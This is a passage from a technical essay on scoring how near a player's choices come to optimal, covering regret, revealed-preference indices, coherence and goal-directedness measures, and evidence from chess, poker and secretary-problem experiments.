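The choice depends mainly on whether the scorer has cardinal utilities. If so, regret or gain should be the principal score, since any score that meets the six formal requirements is a rescaled gain. A percentile or a score in bits can then show how rare such good strategies are. If the scorer has only a ranking and the game involves chance, dominance and worst-case regret are safer than averaged ranks, though they leave some comparisons unresolved.

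| What the scorer has | Score to use | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities, chances and the value of the best strategy | Regret | The values of the best strategy, the worst strategy and random play |
| Utilities and chances, but no way to find the best strategy | Gain over a default, in standard deviations | The default, and the value of the strongest strategy tried |
| Utilities, and a way to draw alternative strategies at random | Strategy percentile or bits, in addition to regret or gain | The weights on the strategies, and the shares that do equally well and better |
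| Utilities, and a model of how other players react | Policy regret | The model, and the set of benchmark strategies |
| A ranking of outcomes, in a one-player game without chance | Position of the outcome, in places or in bits | The number of ties and, for bits, the default distribution |
| A ranking of outcomes and the chances | Stochastic dominance, then worst-case regret | The pairs that dominance leaves open, and the scale for the utilities |
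| A ranking, the chances and some limits on the utilities | Worst-case regret within those limits | The limits, and the utilities that produce the worst case |
| Prizes that depend only on rank, as in the secretary problem | Regret, if the prizes measure utility | The full list of prizes |

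## Measuring closeness when the utility function is unknown

A biologist watching an animal, or an economist studying a household's receipts, can observe behaviour but doesn't know the utility function. They can find the utility function that best fits the behaviour and measure how far the player falls short of maximizing it, but the result is informative only if they restrict which functions are allowed. Otherwise the shortfall is always zero, because a constant utility function makes every strategy optimal.

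Banning constant functions doesn't help in the two-stage example. Each of the six strategies is the only best one for some utility function over the five outcomes:

| Strategy | Utilities that make it the only best one (all others 0) |
|---|---|
| Safe-B | B = 1 |
| Safe-D | D = 1 |
| Risky-AC | A = 2, C = 1 |
| Risky-AE | A = 1, E = 1 |
| Risky-CC | C = 1 |
| Risky-CE | E = 2, C = 1 |

Safe-D, the worst strategy by the original utilities, is a perfect one by the second row.

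### What the scorer has to fix in advance

Every strategy in this game maximizes some utility function because the player never faces the same comparison twice. If tails also led to a choice between A and C, as heads does, a player who took A after heads and C after tails would be maximizing only if A and C had the same utility.

The toy coherence theorem extends this idea to longer games. It covers games without chance events in which the player always sees the current state and utility depends only on the final state. Suppose a player can walk from any room of a house to any other at every step, and the strategy is to stay wherever play starts. A player who starts in the kitchen could have ended in the attic, so staying is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the attic. The reverse holds for a player who starts in the attic, so the two rooms must have equal utility. The same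 reasoning applies to every pair of rooms, so the strategy is optimal only if all rooms have the same utility. According to the theorem, the strategies that are optimal only for a constant utility function are exactly those whose conflicting choices link all the final states, directly or through a chain.

A similar limit applies to near-optimal strategies. Suppose a strategy comes within ε of the best possible utility from every starting point. If it chooses final state A over B from one starting point and B over A from another, the utilities of A and B can differ by at most ε. In the house, if the worst room is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, a player who starts in the worst room and stays there gets 1 less than the best possible utility.

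The theorem depends on restricting utility to final states. If every move could earn its own reward, a reward for standing still would make staying put optimal. The scorer also needs to know what the player would do from several starting points, because a player who spends one day in the kitchen may just like being there. The proof fails if the player is unsure which state they are in.

The scorer has to fix the game as well as the kind of utility function. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function Is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, prove that for any rule that picks one option from every possible menu, however erratic, some finite game produces exactly the same picks. To apply the game to a menu, one removes the branches that lead to options not on the menu and solves the rest by backward induction.

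For example, suppose we observe x chosen over y, y over z, z over x, and x when all three are available. No single ranking explains these choices, but two players with ordinary rankings can produce them. The first player either takes x or passes the decision to the second, who picks y or z. The first ranks z above x and x above y, while the second prefers y to z.

| Menu | What happens | Result |
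|---|---|---|
| x, y | The first player takes x, since passing would lead to y | x |
| y, z | The first player can only pass, and the second picks y | y |
| x, z | The first player passes, since the second can only pick z | z |
| x, y, z | The second would pick y, so the first takes x | x |

An observer who mistook this pair for one person would conclude that the person was irrational. Rehbeck (2014), in *Every choice correspondence is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extends the theorem to allow ties, and Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extend it to choices that vary at random.

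Bossert and Sprumont let every decision point have its own preferences and place no limit on the shape of the game. They cite earlier work in which restrictions make the theory testable again. One approach fixes the game tree and which player moves at each point. Another requires each option to appear at only one end point of the tree. This second restriction rules out a group that picks z from x, y and z but rejects z when it is paired with either x or y, a pattern that some game can produce without the restriction.

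### Fitting a ranking to a record of choices

Once the game and the allowed utility functions are fixed, the scorer can measure closeness in four steps:

1. Restrict the utility functions, for example to rankings of three options.
2. Find the one that explains the most choices.
3. Report what it leaves unexplained.
4. Work out how well the same procedure would do on random choices.

Suppose that in ten choices between pairs, somebody picks x over y four times, y over z three times, z over x twice and x over z once. There are six possible rankings:

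| Ranking, best first | Choices explained |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| z, x, y | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| x, z, y | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| y, z, x | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| y, x, z | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| z, y, x | 2 |

The best ranking explains eight of the ten, which sounds respectable. But a player who tossed a coin for each of the same ten choices would also do fairly well, because the scorer searches for the best ranking afterwards:

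| Choices explained by the best ranking | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for a random player | 28% | 43% | 23% | 6% | 0.6% |

The random player averages 7.1 and reaches eight or more 29 per cent of the time, so these ten choices are weak evidence that this person has a ranking. If the scorer had named the ranking x, y, z before looking, a random player would have matched it in five choices on average, and in eight or more 5.5 per cent of the time. More data also helps. With a hundred choices in the same proportions, the best ranking would explain 80, and a random player would have less than one chance in 100 million of doing as well.

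A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a player who isn't maximizing. Testing whether one ranking explains all ten choices has high power against random choice, since a random player passes only 0.6 per cent of the time. But if the player chose only once from each pair, six of the eight possible patterns would fit a ranking, and a random player would pass 75 per cent of the time. The test in the two-stage example has no power, because every strategy passes.

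Shopping data can have the same weakness. If a household always spends its whole budget, and each year can afford everything it could afford before and more, its purchases can never be inconsistent with one another. It would look perfectly rational even if it chose its groceries at random. The near-perfect scores of Varian's 38 consumers are therefore impressive only to the extent that random purchases from the same budgets would have scored worse.

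An exact test with high power against random choice can still often reject a careful player. Someone who follows the ranking x, y, z but slips in one choice out of ten, on average, will fail the ten-choice test about 65 per cent of the time. Measuring the size of the violations can separate this player from a random one.

### How economists measure the size of a mistake

Suppose a shopper spends 10 euros on basket a on Monday, when basket b would have cost 8. On Tuesday, prices change, and the shopper spends 10 euros on basket b, when a would have cost 9. The shopper bought each basket when the other was cheaper, so the purchases contradict each other. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) compare several indices for such cases and propose their own, the *swaps index*.

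| Index | What it measures | Shopper's score |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | The smallest share to cut from every budget to remove the contradictions | 10% |
| Varian | The same, but with a separate cut for each purchase, averaged | 5% |
| Houtman–Maks | The smallest share of choices to discard | 50% |
| Money pump | What a trader could extract, as a share of spending | 15% |
| Swaps | Better-ranked options that the shopper passed over, per choice | 0.5 |

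A cut of just over 10 per cent makes basket a unaffordable on Tuesday, so only Monday's purchase still shows a preference between the two baskets. Economists usually subtract Afriat's figure, here 0.10, from 1 and report the result as an *efficiency*, here 0.90. Varian's version cuts only Tuesday's budget, which halves the average cut.

Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. A trader could buy b on Monday for 8 euros and a on Tuesday for 9, then sell both baskets to the shopper for the 20 euros the shopper paid. The trader would earn 3 euros, or 15 per cent of the shopper's spending. The index adds up such gains over all the contradictions in the data.

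To compute the swaps index, the scorer takes a ranking and counts, for each choice, the available options that rank above the chosen one. The index is the lowest average count that any ranking gives:

swaps = min over rankings of Σ f(M, c) · (number of options in menu M ranked above c),

where f(M, c) is the share of the data in which the player faced menu M and chose c. If a and b are the only baskets on the menu, either ranking leaves one swap in two choices. The ten choices from pairs have a swaps index of 0.2, which is also their Houtman–Maks score, because passing over the better of two options always counts as one swap.

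The indices differ when menus are larger. Suppose a person follows a ranking of five options except in one choice out of a hundred, when they take something other than the best option from the full menu. Taking the second-best adds 0.01 to the swaps index, and taking the worst adds 0.04. The Houtman–Maks index is 0.01 in both cases. Apesteguia and Ballester point out that the indices of Afriat and Varian depend on the prices of the options, which need not match how good the options are for the person. If the best option is also the cheapest, Varian's index is the same for both mistakes.

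Simply counting contradictions can make a worse choice look like a smaller mistake. One of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples has three options, and we can set the frequencies so that 70 per cent of the consistent choices are between the best and the second-best. Choosing the second-best once from all three options then contradicts 80 per cent of the consistent choices, while choosing the worst once from all three contradicts only 30 per cent.

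Apesteguia and Ballester show that the swaps index is the only index with seven desirable properties. They also prove that it recovers the person's true ranking under many models of random error. But like the strategy percentile, it ignores how much better the other options are. Splitting a better option into ten near-identical versions also adds nine swaps to the same mistake.

The swaps index also treats the best-fitting ranking as a guide to what is good for the person, which others dispute. In the ten choices, the person picked z over x two times out of three, yet the best-fitting ranking puts x above z on indirect evidence. The person always picked x over y and y over z, and a ranking can fit both patterns only by treating the two choices of z over x as mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel, and independently Green and Hojman, proposed a more cautious rule, by which x is better than z only if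 the person never chooses z when x is available. That rule leaves x and z unranked here. The two approaches can also give opposite rankings. In an example from Apesteguia and Ballester, the person rarely chooses between x and z but always picks z, so the cautious rule ranks z higher, while the swaps index ranks x higher because of much larger indirect evidence.

### Coherence as the chance of arising from optimization

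Rankings of options are less use for a strategy in a long game, where each decision offers different possibilities. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, start from the fact that every strategy is optimal for some way of rewarding moves. They therefore ask how often optimization would produce the strategy:

coherence(s) = P(s | optimal for a random reward function) / P(s | drawn at random).

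The numerator is the probability of getting the strategy by drawing a reward between −1 and 1 for each possible move and then picking at random among the strategies that are optimal for those rewards. The denominator is the strategy's probability when all strategies are equally likely. A score of 1 means the strategy provides no evidence either way, and a score of 4 means optimization would produce it four times as often as a random draw would.

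The two-stage example is small enough to work out exactly. If the utilities of the five outcomes are independent draws between −1 and 1, the results are:

| Strategy | Probability of being best | Probability under random play | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-CC | 20.0% | 12.5% | 1.60 |
| Risky-AE | 14.2% | 12.5% | 1.13 |
| Safe-B | 25.8% | 25.0% | 1.03 |
| Safe-D | 25.8% | 25.0% | 1.03 |
| Risky-AC | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
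| Risky-CE | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |

Risky-CC ranks first because it is the strategy that guarantees C, so a player who values C most will always choose it. Safe-B and Safe-D score the same because B and D differ only in their labels once the utilities are random. Risky-AC ties for last, even though it has the second-highest expected utility in the original game. Coherence can therefore help show whether a strategy is the product of some goal, but it does not measure how close the strategy comes to maximizing a particular utility function.

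In larger games the probabilities are too small to estimate directly. Xu and colleagues instead generate many strategies, half by optimization and half at random, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a strategy came from optimization, the strategy's coherence is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80 per cent gives a coherence of 4.

The tests used randomly generated environments with ten states, four actions in each and a discount factor of 0.9. There were no chance events, and the player could always stay in the current state. Only a random number of the possible moves carried rewards, to favour simple goals. The most useful clue to whether a strategy came from optimization was how often it stayed in one state forever. Optimized strategies did this less often. The next most useful clue was how many exits the visited states had, with optimized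 strategies visiting states with more exits, and the third was how long play took to settle into a loop. Combining the clues raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression.

Xu and colleagues found much less to detect in environments where moves had random consequences. When they drew many reward functions for one such environment, the most common optimal strategy appeared only one to three times, about as often as if strategies had been drawn at random. If the environment was as large as the others, this is weak evidence that all strategies were equally likely to be optimal, because ten states and four actions allow over a million strategies, and repeats would be rare even if some were several times as likely as others. The classifiers also failed to separate strategies optimized for a few rewards from those optimized for many.

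Kosoy's measure also covers unknown utility functions, but Xu and colleagues think it is impossible to compute.

In the comments on the post, one of its authors answers a reader's objection with a test that needs no random rewards. The test assumes that utility depends only on which of several end states the player reaches and how long it takes. The scorer first checks whether the player always takes the shortest path to the end state it reaches. Then, for each pair of end states, the scorer looks for a fixed number of steps k such that the player always goes to one unless the other is at least k steps closer. Finally, the scorer checks whether the pairwise results form a ranking. The number of contradictions would measure the player's incoherence, much as the number of unexplained choices measures a shopper's.

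### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It compares how well two models predict the player. One chooses at random. The other pursues a utility function with some degree of competence, and is otherwise as random as possible:

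MEG(s) = max_β E_s[Σ (log π_β(a | x) − log 1/n(x))].

The sum runs over the player's decisions, and the average is over plays of strategy s. In each situation x, the player has n(x) options and takes action a, to which the goal-pursuing model gives probability π_β(a | x). As in Wolpert's measure of rationality, β measures the model's competence, and β = 0 means random choice. Here β can also be negative, which makes bad options more probable than good ones. The scorer uses the β that best predicts the player's actions.

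Take one decision between two options, and a player who picks the better one 75 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model also picks it 75 per cent of the time. Using logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.75 · log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.19 bits.

A player who always picks the better option scores 1 bit, and one who picks at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they score their example, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, at 0.19 nats, which is 0.28 bits.

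Wolpert's measure is β itself, so it depends on the unit of utility. Doubling the utilities halves the best-fitting β. MEG instead measures the quality of the predictions, which doubling the utilities doesn't change. Adding a constant to the utilities changes neither β nor the predictions.

A strategy that always seeks the worst result is as predictable as one that always seeks the best, so Safe-B and Safe-D both score 2 bits under the original utilities. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a minus sign for strategies that do worse than random play, which gives:

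| Strategy | Expected utility | MEG with sign, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-B | 90 | 2.00 |
| Risky-AC | 70 | 0.34 |
| Risky-AE | 50 | 0.004 |
| Risky-CC | 40 | −0.04 |
| Risky-CE | 20 | −0.57 |
| Safe-D | 10 | −2.00 |

This is the order by expected utility, so when the utility function is known, MEG ranks the strategies in this game exactly as regret does. The logarithm of each model probability is β times the difference between the model's values for the action and the situation. On average these differences cancel from one move to the next, as they do in the calculation of regret, and the total depends on the strategy only through its expected utility. MEG is then the smallest change to random play that would achieve the same expected utility. Garrabrant's score uses the same idea but also lets the odds of the coin change, which is why its reversed version gave Safe-B only 1.05 bits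 and Risky-AC 0.26.

When the utility function is unknown, the scorer computes MEG for every allowed function and keeps the highest result. If any utilities for the five outcomes are allowed, all six strategies score the maximum of 2 bits, since each is the unique best strategy for some function. The scores differ again if the allowed functions depend only on whether the player reaches A. Risky-AC and Risky-AE then score 1.5 bits each, and the other four score 0.23 bits each for avoiding A.

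MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a player's decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's state, MEG for goals about tomorrow is at least as high as MEG for goals about next week. A scorer can therefore find evidence of a long-range goal in its early effects. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't establish that the player cares about next week, because MEG for goals about next week may be lower.

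They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The player starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, avoiding a cliff along the top edge, while wind pushes the player an extra square upwards 30 per cent of the time. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment they took a good strategy and replaced a share of its moves with random ones:

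| Share of random moves | MEG for the actual rewards | MEG for the best-fitting rewards found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero as play becomes more random, but with 10 per cent random moves the first is already less than a tenth of the second. This is probably because a few random moves beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, while the other 90 per cent of moves remain easy to predict. Someone who scored the player only against the actual rewards would conclude that it barely pursued them, even though most of its moves were right.

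In the other experiment they made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and scored an optimal strategy each time:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual rewards | MEG for the best-fitting rewards found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MEG for the actual rewards fell by about half because more strategies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence that the player was trying to reach it. MEG for the best-fitting rewards stayed high because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those counted. The best-fitting rewards therefore predict the player's moves better than the actual rewards do, but they misdescribe its goal.

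The first row also shows a flaw in the search. The best-fitting rewards should predict the player's behavior at least as well as the actual rewards, provided the search can represent both, yet the rewards it found score 34.3 and the actual ones 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues searched with a neural network and warn that this can miss the best fit, so their figures for unknown utilities are lower limits.

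MEG has other limitations. The scorer has to be able to run different strategies in the environment, so a record of past play isn't enough. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from different games are hard to compare. Two strategies that differ only in their first move can also get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the game. If the scorer overlooks what the player cares about, even a player who pursues it perfectly will score low. But if utility may depend on the player's own actions, any strategy without randomness gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues give the example that measuring a language model's goals by the text it writes would reveal little.

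### Inconsistent probabilities

A player can also fall short of maximizing utility because their probabilities are inconsistent with each other. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) measures this inconsistency by how much money the player is certain to lose. Suppose a player is willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if a coin lands heads, and also 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it lands tails. If they buy both tickets, they pay 1.20 and get back 1, so they lose 0.20 however the coin lands.

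Selling twice as many tickets doubles the loss without making the buyer any more inconsistent. Schervish and colleagues therefore divide the sure loss by the size of the bets, and use the highest ratio that any combination of bets can achieve. They consider several ways to measure size:

| Size of a single bet | Rate when the sizes are added | Rate when only the largest counts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tickets | 0.10 | 0.20 |
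| The most the buyer can lose on it | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The most the seller can lose on it | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The probabilities are the same in all six cells, so a rate means little unless the method is stated. Schervish and colleagues lean towards counting tickets, which has better mathematical properties. If somebody pays more than 1 for a ticket that always pays 1, the rate based on the buyer's greatest loss is 1 however much they overpay, while counting tickets gives a rate equal to the overpayment.

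They also apply the measure to the common statistical practice of accepting a 5 per cent risk of false alarm in every test, however precise the data. Suppose a test must decide whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, the practice is optimal only for someone who initially gives 0 a probability of about 76 per cent. If the standard deviation is 2, the figure is 67 per cent. The precision of the instrument should not affect this initial probability, so a gambler can exploit the difference. The highest rate of incoherence from trading on these two tests is 0.083, when each bet is measured by the most the statistician can lose on it and these amounts are added together.

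Consistent probabilities can still be wrong. In the two-stage example, a player who assigns 90 per cent to heads and 10 per cent to tails has a rate of zero. This player values Risky-AC at 94, prefers it to Safe-B, and has a regret of 20 if the coin is fair. The ticket buyer, who assigns 60 per cent to each outcome, would value Risky-AC at 0.6 · 100 + 0.6 · 40 = 84, choose Safe-B, and have no regret.

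The ticket buyer's success depends on the arbitrary choice of a zero point for utility. If we add 50 to every utility, Safe-B is worth 140, but the buyer values Risky-AC at 0.6 · 150 + 0.6 · 90 = 144 and switches to it. This happens because the buyer's probabilities add up to 1.2, so Risky-AC gains 60 from the shift and Safe-B gains only 50. Adding a constant wouldn't change the choice of a player whose probabilities add up to 1.

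## What the scores show on recorded play

Chess is useful for comparing the scores because there are records of millions of complete games, and a computer can evaluate every move. A chess program, or *engine*, gives each available move a value in pawns, where +1 is roughly the advantage of an extra pawn. The loss at each decision is the engine's value for its best move minus its value for the move played, so the average loss per move is a form of regret. The share of moves that match the engine's first choice is a rank score, since it uses only the engine's top-ranked move.

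### Average loss and matching moves in chess

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) computed both scores for players of known strength. The usual measure of strength is the *Elo rating*, which rises or falls after each game according to the result and the opponent's rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should average about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. Masters start at about 2200, and recent world champions have been around 2800.

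The games came from tournaments in three periods between 1976 and 2009, and both players in each game had nearly the same rating. The engine Rybka 3 evaluated up to 50 moves in each position, searching 13 moves ahead, with each player's move counted separately. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight turns of every game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. This left between 5,000 and about 25,000 moves in each rating group.

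They did not average the losses in raw pawns. In a separate set of more than 150,000 games, they had found that players' average loss grows as the position becomes more lopsided, and that it is larger for the player who is behind. They therefore replaced each evaluation v with

f(v) = ln(1 + v) if v ≥ 0, and −ln(1 − v) if v < 0,

and measured losses on the new scale. Giving up one pawn costs 0.69 from a level position, 0.41 from two pawns ahead and 0.29 from two pawns behind.

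Some rescaling makes sense because the utility in chess comes from the result, and a player who is five pawns ahead and gives one back will nearly always still win. But Regan and Haworth chose this formula because it evened out the average error of human players, so it may not match the chance of winning. The choice of scale can also affect which player looks better. Losing 1.5 pawns from three pawns ahead is a bigger error in raw pawns than losing one pawn from a level position, but a smaller one on the new scale (0.47 against 0.69). The share of matching moves is the same on either scale.

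These are some of the results for 2006–2009:

| Elo rating | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Average rescaled loss per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1800 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Regret and rank put the twelve rating groups from this period in the same order. That order matches the ratings, except that the 1800 group comes just above the 1900 group.

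Average loss separates the groups more widely, however. The 1600 group loses almost two and a half times as much per move as the 2700 group, while the 2700 group's share of matching moves is only about 1.3 times as high. A model that Regan and Haworth fitted to each group helps to explain this. If the best move has probability p₀, a move that is worse by δ on the new scale has probability

p = p₀^(1/y), where y = e^(−(δ/s)^c).

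The parameter s describes how well the player notices small differences, and c describes how consistently the player avoids bad moves. Suppose a level position has only two legal moves. If one is worse by a twelfth of a pawn, the model predicts that players in the 1600 group choose it 38 per cent of the time and players in the 2700 group 33 per cent. If it is worse by a whole pawn, the figures are 21 and 10 per cent. Strong players differ from weaker ones mainly in avoiding large mistakes, and the share of matching moves does not distinguish these from small ones.

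Even the gap in average loss looks small compared with the difference in results. By the Elo formula, a 2700 player should score 99.8 per cent against a 1600 player. The weaker player has dozens of chances to make a mistake in each game, and one serious mistake can decide the result.

The scores disagree slightly when we compare players of the same rating from different periods. The 2600 group of 1976–1979 matched the engine less often than the 2600 group of 2006–2009 (53.0 per cent against 54.2) but lost less per move (0.061 against 0.064). The 2500 groups show the same pattern. Regan and Haworth give no margins of error. For groups of this size, the standard error of the difference in match rates is between about 0.4 and 1 percentage point, so the disagreement may be due to chance. They conclude from their fitted models that a given rating has meant about the same quality of play throughout,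 with little or no inflation.

A high share of matching moves can also be impossible in principle. If five moves are equally good, a perfect player who chooses among them at random will match the engine only one time in five, with no loss at all. (In practice, people chose the first-listed of several tied moves more often than the others, and Regan and Haworth had to correct for this.)

The engine was fallible. Regan and Haworth put its rating at about 2650 to 2700, based on one designer's estimate of its strength at a similar setting. That is no better than the strongest players whose moves it evaluated. When such a player found a better move than the engine did, both scores counted the move as a mistake. The two scores can agree and still share this error, because they rely on the same evaluations.

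### Errors in solved endgames

Chess positions with up to six pieces can be scored without an engine's estimate, because programmers have used backward induction to determine whether each one is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these results to find *blunders*, which they define as moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They excluded lost positions, where no blunder is possible. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments.

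A position's *blunder potential* measures its difficulty. It is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that a player choosing at random would blunder. Real players blundered much less often. Amateurs behaved roughly as if they were 15 times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and top players about 100 times as likely. If half the legal moves are blunders, this gives a blunder rate of about 6 per cent for amateurs and 1 per cent for top players. If nine tenths are blunders, the rates are about 38 and 8 per cent.

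Blunder rates fell steadily as ratings rose, but they depended more on the position than on the player's rating. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, the weakest blundered less often than the strongest did in positions with a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

Time had a smaller effect. In games where each side had three minutes in total, the blunder rate rose sharply when a player was almost out of time but barely changed while more than ten seconds remained. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, probably because they found the position hard.

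Anderson and colleagues compared the three influences by training a program to predict whether a player would blunder. Half of the 600,000 decisions they used were blunders, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time remaining | 53% |
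| Everything | 75% |

Ratings were more useful for predicting blunders once the position was fixed. For 25 positions that each had over 500 recorded blunders, predictions from the player's rating alone were correct 62 per cent of the time on average. But in a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. These blunders don't seem strategic, since the player had a forced win and could gain nothing by giving it up.

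A player who likes sharp positions may have a higher blunder rate than a weaker player who avoids them, so anyone comparing players on their own games has to check that they faced comparable decisions. Average loss has the same problem, because regret adds up losses over the situations that the player's own strategy leads to.

The benchmark is exact, but the blunder rate only approximates regret because it counts all blunders equally. Turning a win into a loss gives up a whole point and turning it into a draw gives up half a point, so two players with the same blunder rate could differ by a factor of two in the points they lose. The tables are also based on play against a perfect opponent. Anderson and colleagues point out that one of two drawn moves may set the opponent a much harder problem, and choosing the other is a mistake that the tables don't show.

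### Exploitability and results in poker

Poker researchers often score programs by exploitability, which assumes the worst possible opponent. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), an extended version of a 2015 article, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reduced it almost to zero in a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, used a faster version of the counterfactual regret method and ran on 200 networked computers for 68.5 days. Its exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. If somebody played the worst-case strategy against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years, about 61 million hands, Cepheus would still have about one chance in 20 of being ahead. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game essentially solved.

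They then had Cepheus play earlier programs, with two million hands in each match below. Cepheus plays almost perfectly but makes no attempt to find an opponent's weaknesses, so the two columns measure different things:

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
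| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

(Both columns are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the losses have margins of error of about 2 to 3.)

The columns rank 23 of the 28 pairs of programs in the same order. Four of the five exceptions involve Hyperborean 2009, which was easily the most exploitable program but lost less to Cepheus than any of its predecessors. Its programmers had solved the game in separate pieces, which let the program distinguish more situations but gave no guarantee that the combined strategy would be hard to exploit. The fifth, between the last two programs, is within the margin of error.

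Cepheus also played people who visited its website. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands, and measured their results on the other half, so that luck in the first half would not distort the second. The top fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while Hyperborean 2009 lost 18.9 thousandths. We don't know how exploitable these people were, because computing that would require knowing their choices in every possible situation.

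The gap between exploitability and results is much wider in the no-limit version, where players can bet any amount. This version has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute the worst-case opponent. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) therefore uses an opponent that knows the program's strategy and infers from it which cards the program is likely to hold. At each turn, this opponent picks the action that would be best if both players only checked or called afterwards. It wins no more on average than the worst-case opponent would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

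| Strategy | Highest average loss found, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where each match between the top three was decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Act1 lost to Slumbot, although it was the least exploitable of the four programs in the table. Folding every hand is the least exploitable strategy in the table, but it would come last in almost any tournament because it loses the same 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand to every opponent who stays in, however weak.

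Exploitability is therefore a poor guide to results against opponents who don't know the strategy and aren't looking for its weaknesses. It matters more when an opponent can study the program for long enough to find them. Even then, a low figure from Lisý and Bowling's method doesn't show that the program is hard to exploit. Against one program with an accurate view of the cards but few bet sizes, their opponent lost 536 when it used only the program's own bet sizes but won 2,403 with a wider choice.

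### Stopping early in secretary problems

The secretary problem, in which an employer must accept or reject each candidate on the spot, lets us compare how far people's behaviour is from the optimum with how much it costs them. A common finding, going back to Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, is that people stop searching too early. The cost depends on the payoff. Suppose there are 100 candidates and the employer rejects a fixed number before taking the first who beats all the earlier ones:

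| Rejected at the start | Average number seen | Chance of hiring the best | Expected rank of the person hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (optimal for hiring the best) | 74 | 37.1% | 20.0 |
| 25 | 60 | 35.0% | 14.6 |
| 15 | 44 | 28.9% | 10.7 |
| 10 | 33 | 23.5% | 9.6 |

An employer who rejects the first 25 candidates instead of the first 37 sees 19 per cent fewer people on average, but the chance of hiring the best falls by only about 2 percentage points. The employer therefore looks much worse when judged by search length than by regret. If the employer cares about expected rank, stopping earlier improves it from about 20th-best to 15th-best.

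People may stop too early because they are aiming for a good candidate when the experimenter pays only for the best. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people have also stopped too early in experiments that paid more for better candidates. They tended to overestimate the quality of early candidates.

Stopping early lowers the success rate so little that the mistake is also hard to notice. A player would need more than 4,000 games with each of the first two rules before the difference in success rates reached two standard errors. So it is unsurprising that Seale and Rapoport found no evidence of learning among players who saw only ranks.

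Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues got a different result in *Learning When to Stop Searching*, with thousands of players who searched repeatedly. Performance improved greatly over a few games and soon came close to the optimum. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (2017), an earlier version of the study, explains that these players saw each candidate's actual value. They could therefore learn what a good value looked like, which they could not have learned from ranks alone.

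### Language models in repeated games

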